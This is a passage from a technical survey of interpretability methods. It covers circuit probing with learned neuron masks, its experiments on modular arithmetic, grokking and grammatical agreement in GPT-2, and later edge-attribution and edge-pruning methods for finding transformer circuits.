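| Plural | $(0, 3)$ | $(1, 3)$ | $(1, 0)$ |
| Plural | $(0, -3)$ | $(1, -3)$ | $(1, 0)$ |
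| Singular | $(0, 3)$ | $(-1, 3)$ | $(-1, 0)$ |
| Singular | $(0, -3)$ | $(-1, -3)$ | $(-1, 0)$ |

The full outputs group by B, because B writes the larger numbers. The cosine similarity of $(1, 3)$ is 0.8 with the singular output $(-1, 3)$ but −0.8 with the other plural output, $(1, -3)$. In a batch of these four, the probability of picking a neighbour with the same number is

$$\frac{e^{-0.8}}{e^{-0.8}+e^{0.8}+e^{-1}} \approx 0.15$$

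With B masked, outputs for the same number have a similarity of 1 and outputs for different numbers have a similarity of −1. The probability rises to $e/(e+2e^{-1}) \approx 0.79$, so training removes B and keeps A. A third neuron that always wrote zeros would not affect the probability, so only the sparsity term would remove it.

To test the finished mask, Lepori and colleagues store one randomly chosen output for each label, then give every held-out output the label of the nearest stored one. In the example, this always works once B is gone. With the full outputs, the result depends on which ones are stored. If the stored outputs are $(1, 3)$ and $(-1, -3)$, the test mislabels both of the others. Storing only one output per label makes the test strict. Frosst and colleagues point out that their loss can be low even when a label has several separate clusters, and a single stored output would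 represent only one of them.

A good score on this test shows that the kept neurons can produce outputs sorted by the variable, but not that later layers use those outputs, so the researchers also ablate the circuit. Inverting the mask in the example removes A and leaves B, so the block no longer passes on whether the subject is plural. If the model still produces the right verb, it must be getting the subject's number from somewhere else.

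Polysemantic neurons weaken this second test. If A also carried information about tense, removing A would cause errors unrelated to number.

### Telling two algorithms apart

In the first experiment, Lepori and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to compute $a^2 - b^2$ modulo 113. The network could square both inputs and subtract, or it could multiply $a+b$ by $a-b$, since $a^2 - b^2 = (a+b)(a-b)$. The input consisted of $a$, $b$ and a final token, where the network gave its answer. The training set contained 60% of all pairs of integers from 0 to 112.

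They looked for the variables $a^2$ and $-b^2$, which only the first route needs, and $a+b$ and $a-b$, which only the second needs. The table gives the results for the attention block.

| Measurement (%) | $a^2$ | $-b^2$ | $a+b$ | $a-b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit probing accuracy | 99 | 99 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear probe accuracy | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Nonlinear probe accuracy | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
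| Causal abstraction, successful swaps | 98 | 99 | 1 | 1 |
| Task accuracy after ablating the circuit | 0.8 | 0.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Task accuracy after erasing the variable | 1.8 | 1.8 | 35.3 | 35.2 |

The first four rows all indicate that the network squares its inputs, and so does a training experiment. When trained further on $a^2$ alone, the network learned faster than a new network did, and when trained further on $a+b$, it learned more slowly.

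The ablation results are less informative than they look. The circuits for $a^2$ and $-b^2$ each contained about 53% of the parameters, so they must have overlapped, and removing that much of an attention block might ruin the task whatever those neurons did. The experiment had no control that removed random neurons. The masks for $a+b$ and $a-b$ were empty, so the last two ablations removed nothing and accuracy had to stay at 100%. The empty masks are still evidence, because they mean that training found no neurons that helped enough to outweigh the penalty for including them.

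The last row comes from amnesic probing with *LEACE* (2023), a later erasure method that removes all linearly readable information about a property while changing the activations as little as possible. Erasing $a+b$ cut accuracy to 35.3%, even though linear probes could not decode $a+b$. This may be because $a+b$ has 113 possible values. For a property with two values, LEACE removes at most one direction, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes. For $a+b$, it can remove up to 112 of the 128 dimensions in this network's residual stream.

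Lepori and colleagues also tried counterfactual embeddings, which alter an activation until a trained probe reads a different value from it. The linear probes almost always read the new value from the altered activations, but at most 1% of these activations changed the network's answer to the one that value required. They concluded that the method had produced activations that misled the probe and were unusable by the rest of the network. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that such methods offer few guarantees against damaging other properties.

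Causal abstraction did better here, and unlike circuit probing, it can give an intermediate variable a new value. When it replaced the network's $a^2$ with the square of another number, $a'$, the network answered $a'^2 - b^2$ in 98% of cases. A mask can only delete the neurons that compute $a^2$. Lepori and colleagues explain that nobody knows how several circuits in one block combine into the single vector that the block adds to the stream, so there is no way to exchange just one circuit's part. Ablation can therefore show that the answer depends on a circuit's neurons, but not that the answer follows the variable's value.

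### Shared and separate variables

The second experiment tested whether a network reuses a computation that two tasks share. One transformer learned both tasks, with an extra token specifying which to perform. Task 1 combined $a \bmod 29$ with $b \bmod 31$, and Task 2 combined $a \bmod 29$ with $c \bmod 23$. Every input contained all three numbers, so one was irrelevant in each task.

Circuit probing and linear probes generally found the two variables that each task needed but not the irrelevant one. Nonlinear probes also read the irrelevant variable with high accuracy, as one might expect from Hewitt and Liang's results. Causal abstraction confirmed the relevant variables: 93–94% of swaps succeeded in the attention block and 3–4% in the MLP block.

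Lepori and colleagues then removed each circuit and tested the network on both tasks:

| Circuit removed | Task used to find it | Task 1 correct (%) | Task 2 correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder of $a$ (both tasks need it) | Task 1 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Remainder of $a$ (both tasks need it) | Task 2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Remainder of $b$ (only Task 1 needs it) | Task 1 | 3.2 | 28.1 |
| Remainder of $c$ (only Task 2 needs it) | Task 2 | 48.0 | 4.8 |

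Removing the circuit for $a$ ruined both tasks, whichever task the researchers had used to find it. This fits the idea that the network computes the remainder once and uses it for both. Removing the circuit for $b$ or $c$ ruined the task that needed it and left the other partly working.

These ablations covered only the matrix that produces the attention block's queries, keys and values. The circuits for $b$ and $c$ were mostly distinct in that matrix but overlapped almost completely in the block's output matrix, so the researchers did not ablate the output matrix. The table therefore shows some separation in the part of the block where they had already seen it. Removing both parts of each circuit would presumably have hurt the other task more. The separation also partly followed the attention heads. Head 1 did much of the computation for $b$ and head 2 did much of it for $c$, though no head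 served only one variable.

The model reused $a$ in both tasks, whereas the networks of Csordás and colleagues learned addition twice. Sharing may have been easier here because $a$ was at the same position in each task and needed no extra routing.

### Following a circuit through training

Circuit probing can also track when a variable appears during training. The third experiment used a network that shows grokking, a long delay between memorising the training examples and generalising to new ones. Power, Burda and colleagues named the effect in *Grokking* (2022) after seeing it in small transformers trained on arithmetic tables. When they trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97, its training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely rose for the first 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to catch up.

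The sudden rise suggests that the network finds the general solution all at once. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, showed that in one case it had been developing gradually. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113 and worked out the algorithm it had learned. The network places each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$. It then adds angles using identities such as

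$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

and scores every possible answer $c$ by $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is largest when $c$ is correct. With one value of $k$, some wrong answers would score 0.998 of the maximum. The network used five values, and their waves all peak together only at the right answer.

Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, so they could measure how much the network relied on them at any point in training. They removed these frequencies from the output and measured the loss on the training examples, which rises as the network comes to depend on the algorithm. They also measured how well the network did with only these frequencies kept. The network memorised its training examples in the first 1,400 epochs. It then built the general algorithm until about epoch 9,400, while its accuracy on new examples barely changed. Test loss dropped only in the next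 phase, up to epoch 14,000, as the network lost what it had memorised.

They attribute this last phase to weight decay, a penalty on large weights that favours the algorithm needing smaller ones. Their networks never generalised without some form of regularisation, though Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step run. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) concludes that no unified explanation of grokking exists yet.

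*Grokking as a Subspace Search*, by Jeong, Kim and Hwang (December 2026), gave an explanation of grokking for one family of tasks. One task was to combine two of the 120 possible reorderings of five objects. A small network memorised its examples after a median of 390 steps and generalised after 64,050. Before training, they calculated which part of the 120-dimensional input space a network should end up using. The task's symmetry limits the candidates to one family of subspaces. From these they took the smallest that let a network tell all 120 reorderings apart and separate right answers from wrong ones as widely as possible, which left two 16-dimensional subspaces. When they confined the network to one of these from the start, it generalised after 150 steps. In ordinary runs, the embeddings moved towards one of the two subspaces during the delay between memorising and generalising, which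 again suggests steady progress that accuracy doesn't reveal.

These measurements require either a fully understood network or a task with convenient mathematics, whereas circuit probing requires only a guess at one variable. Lepori and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on $a^2 + b$ modulo 113, using a third of all pairs, and probed for $a^2$ throughout training. The network's accuracy on new pairs rose slowly until epoch 10,000, then climbed quickly and was nearly perfect by epoch 17,500. Circuit probing accuracy for $a^2$ in the attention block rose gradually and passed 90% before epoch 10,000. As in modular addition, the network had built this part of the general solution before its accuracy on new pairs rose sharply.

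The baseline for that 90% is about 50%, which a block could score by passing on the value of $a$ without squaring it. Modulo 113, each nonzero square comes from two numbers. For example, 2 and 111 both square to 4. If the stored output for the label 4 comes from an input with $a = 2$, such a block will get other inputs with $a = 2$ right and those with $a = 111$ wrong.

A linear probe, by contrast, was almost perfectly accurate on $a^2$ from near the start of training. To check which method was misleading, Lepori and colleagues searched the trained network for $b^2$, which the task doesn't use. Circuit probing reached 54.9%, close to the 50% baseline, while the linear probe reached 100%. The network needs $b$, so the residual stream has to carry it, and the probe could learn which square belongs to each value of $b$. This probably also explains its early success with $a^2$.

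The loss function alone doesn't explain circuit probing's advantage. A linear probe trained with the same nearest neighbours loss and tested in the same way was inaccurate in all three arithmetic experiments, and in this one it couldn't distinguish the variable the network uses from the unused one.

However, ablating the "circuit" for $b^2$ also destroyed the network's performance. Lepori and colleagues say that the effect of removing these neurons is hard to predict, since they don't compute $b^2$. Performance probably dropped because the neurons carry $b$ itself, which the network needs. A drop in performance after ablation shows only that the network needs the ablated neurons. It is evidence about the variable only if the circuit has also passed the nearest neighbour test, and even then the network may need those neurons for another purpose. Causal abstraction gave a clearer result. As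 training progressed, swapping $a^2$ began to change the answer as predicted, but swapping $b^2$ never did.

### Grammatical agreement in GPT-2

In the fourth experiment, Lepori and colleagues moved from arithmetic to pretrained language models, where nobody knows the full algorithm. They studied two rules of English in GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium. A verb must agree with its subject ("the keys are", not "the keys is"), and a reflexive pronoun must agree with the noun it refers to ("the consultants injured themselves"). They hypothesized that the models compute whether the subject or noun is singular or plural just before predicting the verb or pronoun.

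They trained each mask on 2,000 sentence beginnings with one distracting noun, such as "the authors behind the assistants", and took the block's output at the last token. They then removed the circuit and checked whether the model still scored the grammatical word above the ungrammatical one, such as "are" above "is". They also tested sentences with two distracting nouns, which were absent from the mask's training data.

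This time they had a control for general damage. For each circuit, they drew five random subnetworks from the neurons outside it, with the same number of parameters in every matrix. (This would have been impossible in the first experiment, where the circuits took up more than half of the parameters.)

In GPT-2 small, the largest drop for both rules came from the attention block in layer 6 (counting from zero). Removing the circuit there made the model substantially worse at telling singular from plural, whether there were one or two distracting nouns, while removing the random subnetworks did no harm. The nearest neighbour test supports this location. Accuracy in the MLP blocks rose after layer 6, and since an MLP block processes each token position separately, an attention block must have first brought in the information from other positions.

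The ablated model still produced sensible text. After "The surgeons behind the dancer", "were" fell from near the top of the model's 15 most likely next tokens to the bottom, "are" and "have" disappeared from the list, and "is" entered it. Most of the other candidates stayed on it. This is better evidence than accuracy alone that the circuit is involved in grammatical number rather than in language generally.

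The circuits for verbs and for pronouns shared few neurons, although they were in the same block and both relied most on heads 0, 3 and 7. So GPT-2 small may compute grammatical number separately for the two rules. But the researchers didn't report whether masks from repeated runs on the same rule overlap more, and Bayazit and colleagues found that masks for a single set of facts can differ almost completely.

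Lepori and colleagues also looked for where the models first compute whether a noun is plural. In sentences such as "the farmer near the parents", they trained masks on the number of the last noun, "parents", which is not the subject. They found circuits in the earliest MLP blocks, at layer 0 of the small model and layer 1 of the medium one. Removing these circuits reduced subject-verb agreement nearly to chance, even though the masks had never been trained on the subject's number, so the circuits seem to detect number in nouns generally. Together with the result for layer 6, this suggests that GPT-2 small identifies plural nouns almost immediately and moves the relevant noun's number to the end of the sentence several layers later. Linear probes couldn't have separated these steps, because they decode number almost perfectly from the early layers onwards.

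The search was less successful in GPT-2 Medium. For reflexive pronouns, it found a circuit in the attention block of layer 7, and the random controls again did no harm. For subject-verb agreement, removing a circuit never caused a substantial drop in performance, though removing those in the attention blocks of layers 7 and 18 had small effects. Lepori and colleagues suggest that several blocks may compute the subject's number redundantly. Circuit probing would miss this because it ablates one block at a time, and the others could still supply the number, as in an OR gate.

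A search can also fail because the variable is spread over several blocks, or because the model computes it at a different token position from the one tested. The paper therefore concludes that circuit probing can provide evidence that a model performs a computation, but can't yet show that the model doesn't perform it. It warns against relying on circuit probing alone to check a deployed model for social bias, because a failed search for a variable such as gender could easily be mistaken for proof that the model ignores it.

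## How circuit probing relates to subnetwork probing and edge methods

Circuit probing grew out of work on learned masks rather than circuit discovery, despite its name. In "Break It Down" (January 2023), Lepori and colleagues used the learned masks of Csordás, Cao and others but replaced random sampling with continuous sparsification. Lepori, Pavlick and Serre described the software in September, and circuit probing followed in November. ACDC had appeared in April and edge attribution patching in October, so circuit probing developed at about the same time as automated circuit discovery. Both are related to subnetwork probing, which Conmy and colleagues adapted as a competing method to ACDC.

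The word "circuit" also means different things in the two lines of work. In ACDC, a circuit is a set of connections that runs through the whole model, while in circuit probing it is a set of neurons inside one attention or MLP block.

### What goes in and what comes out

The table compares the methods in their original forms, so subnetwork probing here means Cao and colleagues' version.

| | Subnetwork probing | Knowledge-critical masks | ACDC | Edge attribution patching | Circuit probing |
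|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The researcher supplies | Examples with task labels | Target facts, control facts and ordinary text | Clean and corrupted prompts, a metric and a threshold | Clean and corrupted prompts, a task metric and the number of edges to keep | Inputs labelled by a hypothesised variable, a block and a token position |
| Unit masked or scored | Weights, neurons or whole matrices, in all layers | Weights or neurons, in the upper half of the layers | Edges | Edges | Neurons in one block |
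| Replacement for removed parts | Zero | Zero | Value on the corrupted prompt | Value on the corrupted prompt (effect estimated from gradients) | Zero |
| What is optimised | Accuracy on the labels, with few parts kept | Suppression of the target facts, with little other change and few weights removed | No training: a greedy search drops edges that barely change the output | No training: a ranking by estimated effect | Grouping of the block's outputs by label, with few neurons kept |
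| Result | A subnetwork and a trained output layer | A set of weights to delete | A subgraph | A subgraph | A set of neurons |
| Claim it supports | These parts are sufficient for the task, given the new output layer | Deleting these weights suppresses these facts | These edges roughly reproduce the model's output on these prompts | These edges probably matter, and real patches should confirm it | These neurons can sort inputs by the variable and, if ablation does harm, the model needs them |

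Subnetwork probing and circuit probing both search without using the model's own answers. Subnetwork probing runs the whole masked model and trains a new output layer on the result. Circuit probing runs the layers before the chosen block as usual, then trains the mask using the masked block's output. It uses the later layers only after the search, when the researcher removes the circuit and tests the model's behaviour.

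*The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) separates methods that return a subgraph from methods that locate a given variable in the activations without relating neurons to each other. It places subnetwork probing and ACDC in the first group. Circuit probing falls between the two groups because it starts from a given variable but returns parts of the model.

### "The keys to the cabinet"

Suppose a researcher wants to know how a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". The researcher would need many similar sentences for each method, and would use each method to answer a different question about how the model processes them.

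For subnetwork probing, the researcher would label the sentences "singular" or "plural" and look for a subnetwork whose weights are enough to tell them apart. This subnetwork could span every layer. High accuracy would suggest that the model can work out the subject's number, but not that it does so when it chooses a verb.

A knowledge-critical mask would identify which weights to delete so that the model no longer prefers "are". Bayazit and colleagues point out that their method needs no corrupted prompts. But their loss would need to change, because it pushes the model towards giving every token the same probability. Applied unchanged to this sentence, it would suppress the prediction of a verb as well as the choice between "is" and "are".

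ACDC and edge attribution patching need a corrupted prompt, here "The key to the cabinet". *Beyond Patching* (2026) uses a simpler version of the task in its benchmark, with "The author" and "The authors" as the two prompts and the logit of "is" minus the logit of "are" as the metric. ACDC would find which edges must keep their clean values for the output to stay nearly the same. Edge attribution patching would estimate how much the metric would change if one edge at a time took its corrupted value. Both methods produce a set of edges, perhaps from an early MLP block to a middle-layer head and on to a late MLP block.

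For circuit probing, the researcher would label the sentence "plural", choose a block, and look for the neurons in it whose output at "cabinet" differs between plural and singular subjects. The researcher would use the verb "are" only at the ablation stage.

### A route without a variable

*Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) aims to find a circuit that maps the subject to the correct verb form. ACDC can find such a circuit, but it doesn't identify what information each edge carries. The two prompts differ only in "keys" and "key", so an edge that matters must carry something that depends on that word. It might carry the word itself, the fact that the subject is plural, or the already selected verb form "are", and this may vary between edges. Conmy and colleagues leave this interpretation to the researcher.

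Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, show how much work it can take to interpret a model component. They used activation patching on Google's Gemma 2B and found that head 7 in layer 13 had the largest effect on the verb. To learn what information the head carried, they found the direction in which its outputs varied most, which clearly separated singular from plural subjects. One neuron in the same layer's MLP responded to the head's output, promoting plural verb forms when its activation was positive and singular forms when it was negative.

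They then added the direction, found on English sentences, to the head's output on Spanish sentences with singular subjects, and the model switched to plural verbs. Subtracting the direction when the subject was plural made the model switch to singular verbs. Patching had found the head, but only these further experiments justified calling its signal "subject number".

### A variable without a route

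Circuit probing has the opposite limitation. It can find neurons whose output depends on the subject's number, and ablation can show that the model needs them, but neither step identifies which later components use this output.

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) looked for both the neurons that carry subject-verb agreement and the attention head they act through. They studied Pythia-1b, an open model with 16 layers, using the example "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". They scored MLP neurons by multiplying each activation by a gradient, a method related to attribution patching, and then intervened on the highest-scoring neurons to check their effects. To find out which head a neuron acted through, they changed the neuron's value and measured the effect on the verb, then made the same change while holding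 a head's input at its original value. Any part of the effect that disappeared must have passed through that head. In the final model, 18 neurons and one head carried most of the agreement signal.

The circuit changed during training. The model had learned subject-verb agreement by step 2,000 of 143,000, when it got both members of 99.0% of sentence pairs right. Two heads carried the subject's number early in training, but a different head did so later. Many of the same neurons mattered throughout, though the heads they acted through changed. A researcher who applied circuit probing to the MLP blocks at the subject might have found much the same neurons at both stages and missed this change.

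### Does the training find the variable or impose it?

A mask trained to group outputs by number may select neurons that the model uses to represent number, or it may put together a combination that the model never uses. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, raise this objection to circuit searches that use zero ablation, as circuit probing does, or mean ablation. They argue that these ablations push the model away from its normal activations, so pruning "might simply learn a new solution", as masks over random networks do. They recommend using corrupted activations instead, which supply evidence for the wrong answer.

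The GPT-2 results give some support to this worry. In GPT-2 small, Lepori and colleagues found masks that separated singular from plural subjects in most of the attention blocks, but ablation mainly implicated the one in layer 6. The other blocks may encode the subject's number without the model relying on it, or the masks may have created the grouping. Similarly, *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) reports that ordinary probes stayed accurate even on components outside the circuit in a transformer trained to find formulas that fit data.

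Circuit probing leaves little room for creating a computation the network lacks, because the mask can only delete neurons, the block's input stays the same, and there is no trained output layer that could learn the task. In the arithmetic experiments, the search found nothing for $a+b$ or $a-b$ and stayed near the baseline for $b^2$. Accuracy for $a^2$ was also low early in training, so a mask could not produce the variable from an untrained network.

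These arithmetic controls are less reassuring for grammar. A lucky selection of neurons is unlikely to sort inputs into 57 groups, one for each square modulo 113, but it could much more easily sort them into singular and plural. The random subnetworks in the GPT-2 experiments show that the damage was specific to the chosen neurons, but not that the model uses those neurons to represent grammatical number.

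Two further controls would help: training masks on a GPT-2 with randomly reset layers, as Cao and colleagues did with BERT, and giving each noun an arbitrary label, as Hewitt and Liang did for probes. If a mask can group sentences by arbitrary labels, its success with "singular" and "plural" is weak evidence.

Edge methods avoid this problem because they do not train towards a named variable, but their results also depend on the researcher's choices. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites work in which different sentence templates for the indirect object task produced systematically different circuits.

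A more direct test is to change the variable and check whether the model's answer changes accordingly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends data with such changes for making probes more causal. Researchers can also build the test into the search.

### Masks trained on causal requirements

Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, did this four months before circuit probing appeared. They studied variable binding, the association of a variable with its value, in LLaMA-13B. Suppose a prompt sets $x$ to 52 and $y$ to 30 and asks for $x+y$. They hypothesised that some components copy the value of $x$ to the last token, where the model combines it with $y$. They stated two requirements for those components:

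- If their activations come from a prompt where $x$ is 14, the answer should change from 82 to 44.
- If their activations come from a prompt that asks for $x-y$ instead, the answer should stay 82.

They trained one mask entry for each of the model's 1,640 heads and MLP blocks to meet both requirements while patching as few components as possible. A component with an entry of 0 took its value from the other prompt, so the zeros marked the components they were looking for. The search used 90 training examples and found nine heads, mostly in the middle layers, and one MLP block.

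The table shows how often the model gave the required answer on new prompts, judged by its first digit. Training used only addition and subtraction.

| Components patched | New $x$: answer changes (%) | New operation: answer stays (%) | New $x$ in multiplication: answer changes (%) | Switch between addition and multiplication: answer stays (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 91 | 11 | 93 |
| Ten, trained on the first requirement only | 93 | 11 | 82 | 13 |
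| Ten, trained on both requirements | 84 | 82 | 84 | 91 |

With only the first requirement, the search found ten MLP blocks, mostly in late layers, and only one of them was also in the other set. Davies and colleagues suggest that these blocks write the finished answer. Patching them from the prompt with $x=14$ gives 44, which meets the requirement, but patching them from the subtraction prompt gives 22. A mask can therefore satisfy an incomplete description of a variable by selecting components that don't carry it. The search never used multiplication, so the results on multiplication are good evidence that the components found with the full set of requirements do carry the value of $x$.

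Davies and colleagues contrast their method with ACDC, which looks for parts that preserve the model's behaviour. Their patches can also be designed to change that behaviour. Unlike circuit probing, their search requires the components to affect the answer in a particular way. But the researcher has to know what the answer should be after each patch, and the method as they used it cannot identify which neurons in a head or block matter.

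For "The keys to the cabinet", a researcher could require that activations from "The key to the cabinet" change "are" to "is", and that activations from "The keys to the cabinets" leave "are" unchanged. The second requirement would rule out components that track the nearest noun. But the late components that write the verb would meet both requirements, so the researcher would need a third to exclude them.

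### Later uses of circuit probing

Few other researchers appear to have used circuit probing by late 2026, and little criticism addresses it specifically. Subnetwork probing has been used more since its introduction, both in its original form, which Kumon and Yanaka used in 2025, and through Conmy and colleagues' adaptation. *CircuitProbe* (2026) describes an unrelated method that predicts which layers of a model matter for reasoning.

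Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) provide the one clear application by another group, in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*. They trained a two-layer transformer to predict people's choices in dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. They worked out a weight for each type of character, such as a doctor or a criminal, from the trained model and added up the weights on each side. The variable they searched for was which side had the higher total.

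In the second layer's MLP block, circuit probing kept 45 of 256 neurons, and the nearest neighbour test reached 95.1%. Removing the circuit lowered the model's agreement with the labels only from 92.1% to 90.9%. Always choosing the more common label would give 77.7% agreement, so removing the circuit eliminated about 8% of the model's advantage over that baseline. Removing random neurons had almost no effect.

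Goel and colleagues say the neurons causally implement the model's moral scores, but the model evidently performs almost as well without them. The residual stream may already contain the preference when it reaches this block, in which case the block's outputs could be well sorted but add little. The variable is also very close to the model's final choice, so the experiment is a weak test of whether circuit probing can find an intermediate step.

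## Better edge scores, learned edge masks and tests of the circuits found (2024–2026)

Edge attribution patching is fast because it estimates the effect of each patch from a single gradient, but the estimates can be badly wrong. From 2024, some researchers worked on better estimates, while others trained a mask over all the edges together instead of scoring them one by one. As finding circuits took less compute, researchers could extract many for the same task and compare them. The circuits often differed, which raised the question of what tests a circuit should pass before researchers trust it.

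### Flat and curved responses

Suppose an edge carries a number $e$, which is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the metric is $L = 4e - e^2$. Patching the edge lowers the metric from 4 to 0. But edge attribution patching gives the edge a score of 0, because the slope of $L$ is $4 - 2e$, which is zero at $e = 2$. A small change in $e$ there has almost no effect, even though a large one does. If the metric is $L = e^2$ instead, patching again lowers it from 4 to 0, but the slope at the clean value is 4, so the estimated change is $4 \times (0 - 2) = -8$ and the edge gets a score of 8.

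Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, proposed averaging the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean prompt. They call the method EAP-IG, for edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, the technique that Hao and colleagues had applied to attention links and Dai and colleagues to neurons. If $z$ and $z'$ are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, the score of an edge from component $u$ to component $v$ is

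$$\left|\big(u(x') - u(x)\big)^T\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial L\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\big)}{\partial\,\mathrm{in}_v}\right|$$

With $m = 2$, the method takes one gradient halfway between the prompts and one at the clean prompt. If $e$ rises linearly with the input, it is 1 at the halfway point. The slopes of $L = 4e - e^2$ at these two points are 2 and 0, which average 1. Multiplying this average by the change in $e$, −2, gives an estimate of −2.

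| Response | True change | One gradient | Two steps | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4e - e^2$ (flat at the clean value) | −4 | 0 | −2 | −3.2 |
| $e^2$ (steep at the clean value) | −4 | −8 | −6 | −4.8 |

Neither estimate is exact after five steps, the number Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov used, but the two edges now have fairly similar scores.

EAP-IG blends the clean and corrupted embeddings of the whole prompt, so every component changes at once and $m$ backward passes supply the gradients for all edges. Blending only one component's output at a time would match a real patch more closely, but it would take $m$ passes for each component. Blending also allows KL divergence to be used as the metric, since its gradient is zero on the clean prompt but not at the blended inputs.

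On six tasks in GPT-2 small, circuits found with EAP-IG were more faithful than those found with EAP, but both kinds shared most of their components with circuits found by real activation patching. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov concluded that researchers should compare circuits by faithfulness rather than overlap. A circuit can contain nearly all the right components and still fail because it lacks one edge the answer depends on.

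### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, asked where the error in attribution patching comes from. If a patch changes an activation $a$ by $\delta$, the true change in the metric is

$$L(a+\delta) - L(a) = \delta^T\nabla L + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^T H\,\delta + \dots$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the metric. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. Le Cun and colleagues had used the second term to score weights for pruning, on the assumption that the first was zero.

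Zhang and Wang found that the curvature comes mostly from the rest of the network, rather than from the patched component itself (for example, from a neuron's nonlinear function). The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the component's own, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Correcting the estimate with the component's own curvature produced errors of over 750%, larger than with no correction.

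The full matrix $H$ is far too large to compute for every component, but the correction needs only the product $H\delta$. A program can get this by differentiating $\delta^T\nabla L$, which takes one extra backward pass. In both examples above, the corrected estimate is exactly −4 because those responses have no third-order term.

When the response curves more sharply, the correction can overshoot. With $L = e^5$, the true change is −32, attribution patching estimates −160, and the corrected estimate is +160. Zhang and Wang therefore split the patch into several smaller steps and correct each one. In this example, two steps give +5, which is much closer to the true change but still has the wrong sign. They show that the bound on the remaining error is inversely proportional to the square of the number of steps.

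They tested the method on 14 combinations of model and task. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected once | Corrected in five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-2 small, greater-than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
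| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Too slow |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | Too slow |

Five corrected steps took about as much compute as ten steps of integrated gradients applied to one head at a time, and the two methods were usually about equally accurate. At 8 billion parameters, integrated gradients would have taken around 25 GPU-days per task, while a single correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours. The correction helped much less with factual recall, where errors of 32% to 64% remained after five steps. A single correction made the estimate worse in only one case, Pythia-410M on the indirect object task.

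Zhang and Wang also use the size of the second term relative to the first to flag estimates that are likely to be wrong. They run attribution patching on every component, then correct only those where this ratio is high. On GPT-2 small, this achieved 97% of the improvement from correcting every component, with 28% of the computation. One flagged head, 4.11, has the seventh-largest true effect on the indirect object task. Attribution patching ranked it 27th, and the correction moved it up to 12th. However, the ratio also flags many good estimates. In Pythia-410M, one threshold caught 89% of the estimates with errors above 50%, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged had errors that large.

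The method scores components rather than edges, and it patches each one separately. If two components can replace each other, both would still score close to zero, because patching either one alone does have almost no effect. Accounting for such interactions would require the second derivatives for every pair of components.

### Scores without corrupted prompts

All these methods need a corrupted prompt for each clean one, and the choice of corruption affects which components they find. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (November 2026) rank components using only paraphrases of the same prompt. They take 100 examples of a task, write five paraphrases of each, and compute the gradient of the task loss with respect to the model's weights. Averaging over each example's paraphrases cancels some of the effect of wording.

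They then stack the 100 averaged gradients for each attention or MLP block into a matrix and apply singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions the gradients share. They keep the smallest set of directions that accounts for 95% of the gradients' total squared size. A head or MLP matrix scores high if the gradients in its block point in similar directions across examples and its weights make up a large part of the shared directions.

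To test the ranking, the researchers replaced the outputs of the top-ranked heads with corrupted values and measured how quickly performance fell. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, the method did about as well as edge attribution patching and EAP-IG, and on four it did better than both when the researchers replaced ten heads or fewer. On the indirect object task, the top ten heads from both this method and EAP-IG were all in the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues had found. Ranking heads by gradient size alone worked much less well, so the decomposition helps.

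The method still usually needs a contrast, because the task loss is usually a logit difference and a researcher has to choose a wrong answer to compute it. It also ranks heads and MLP matrices without identifying the connections between them. Nine heads in the first three layers helped with all twelve tasks, which fits the earlier evidence that heads are often general-purpose.

### Learned masks on edges

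*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, by Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), returns to learned masks. It puts a mask on each edge, whereas Conmy and colleagues' version of subnetwork probing masked components. Bhaskar and colleagues train all the masks at once, so each mask can adjust to the presence or absence of other edges.

An ordinary transformer makes this difficult because every later component reads the same running sum, so nobody can remove a head's output for one reader while keeping it for another. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore store the components' outputs in a list instead of adding them up. Each component then computes its own sum from the list:

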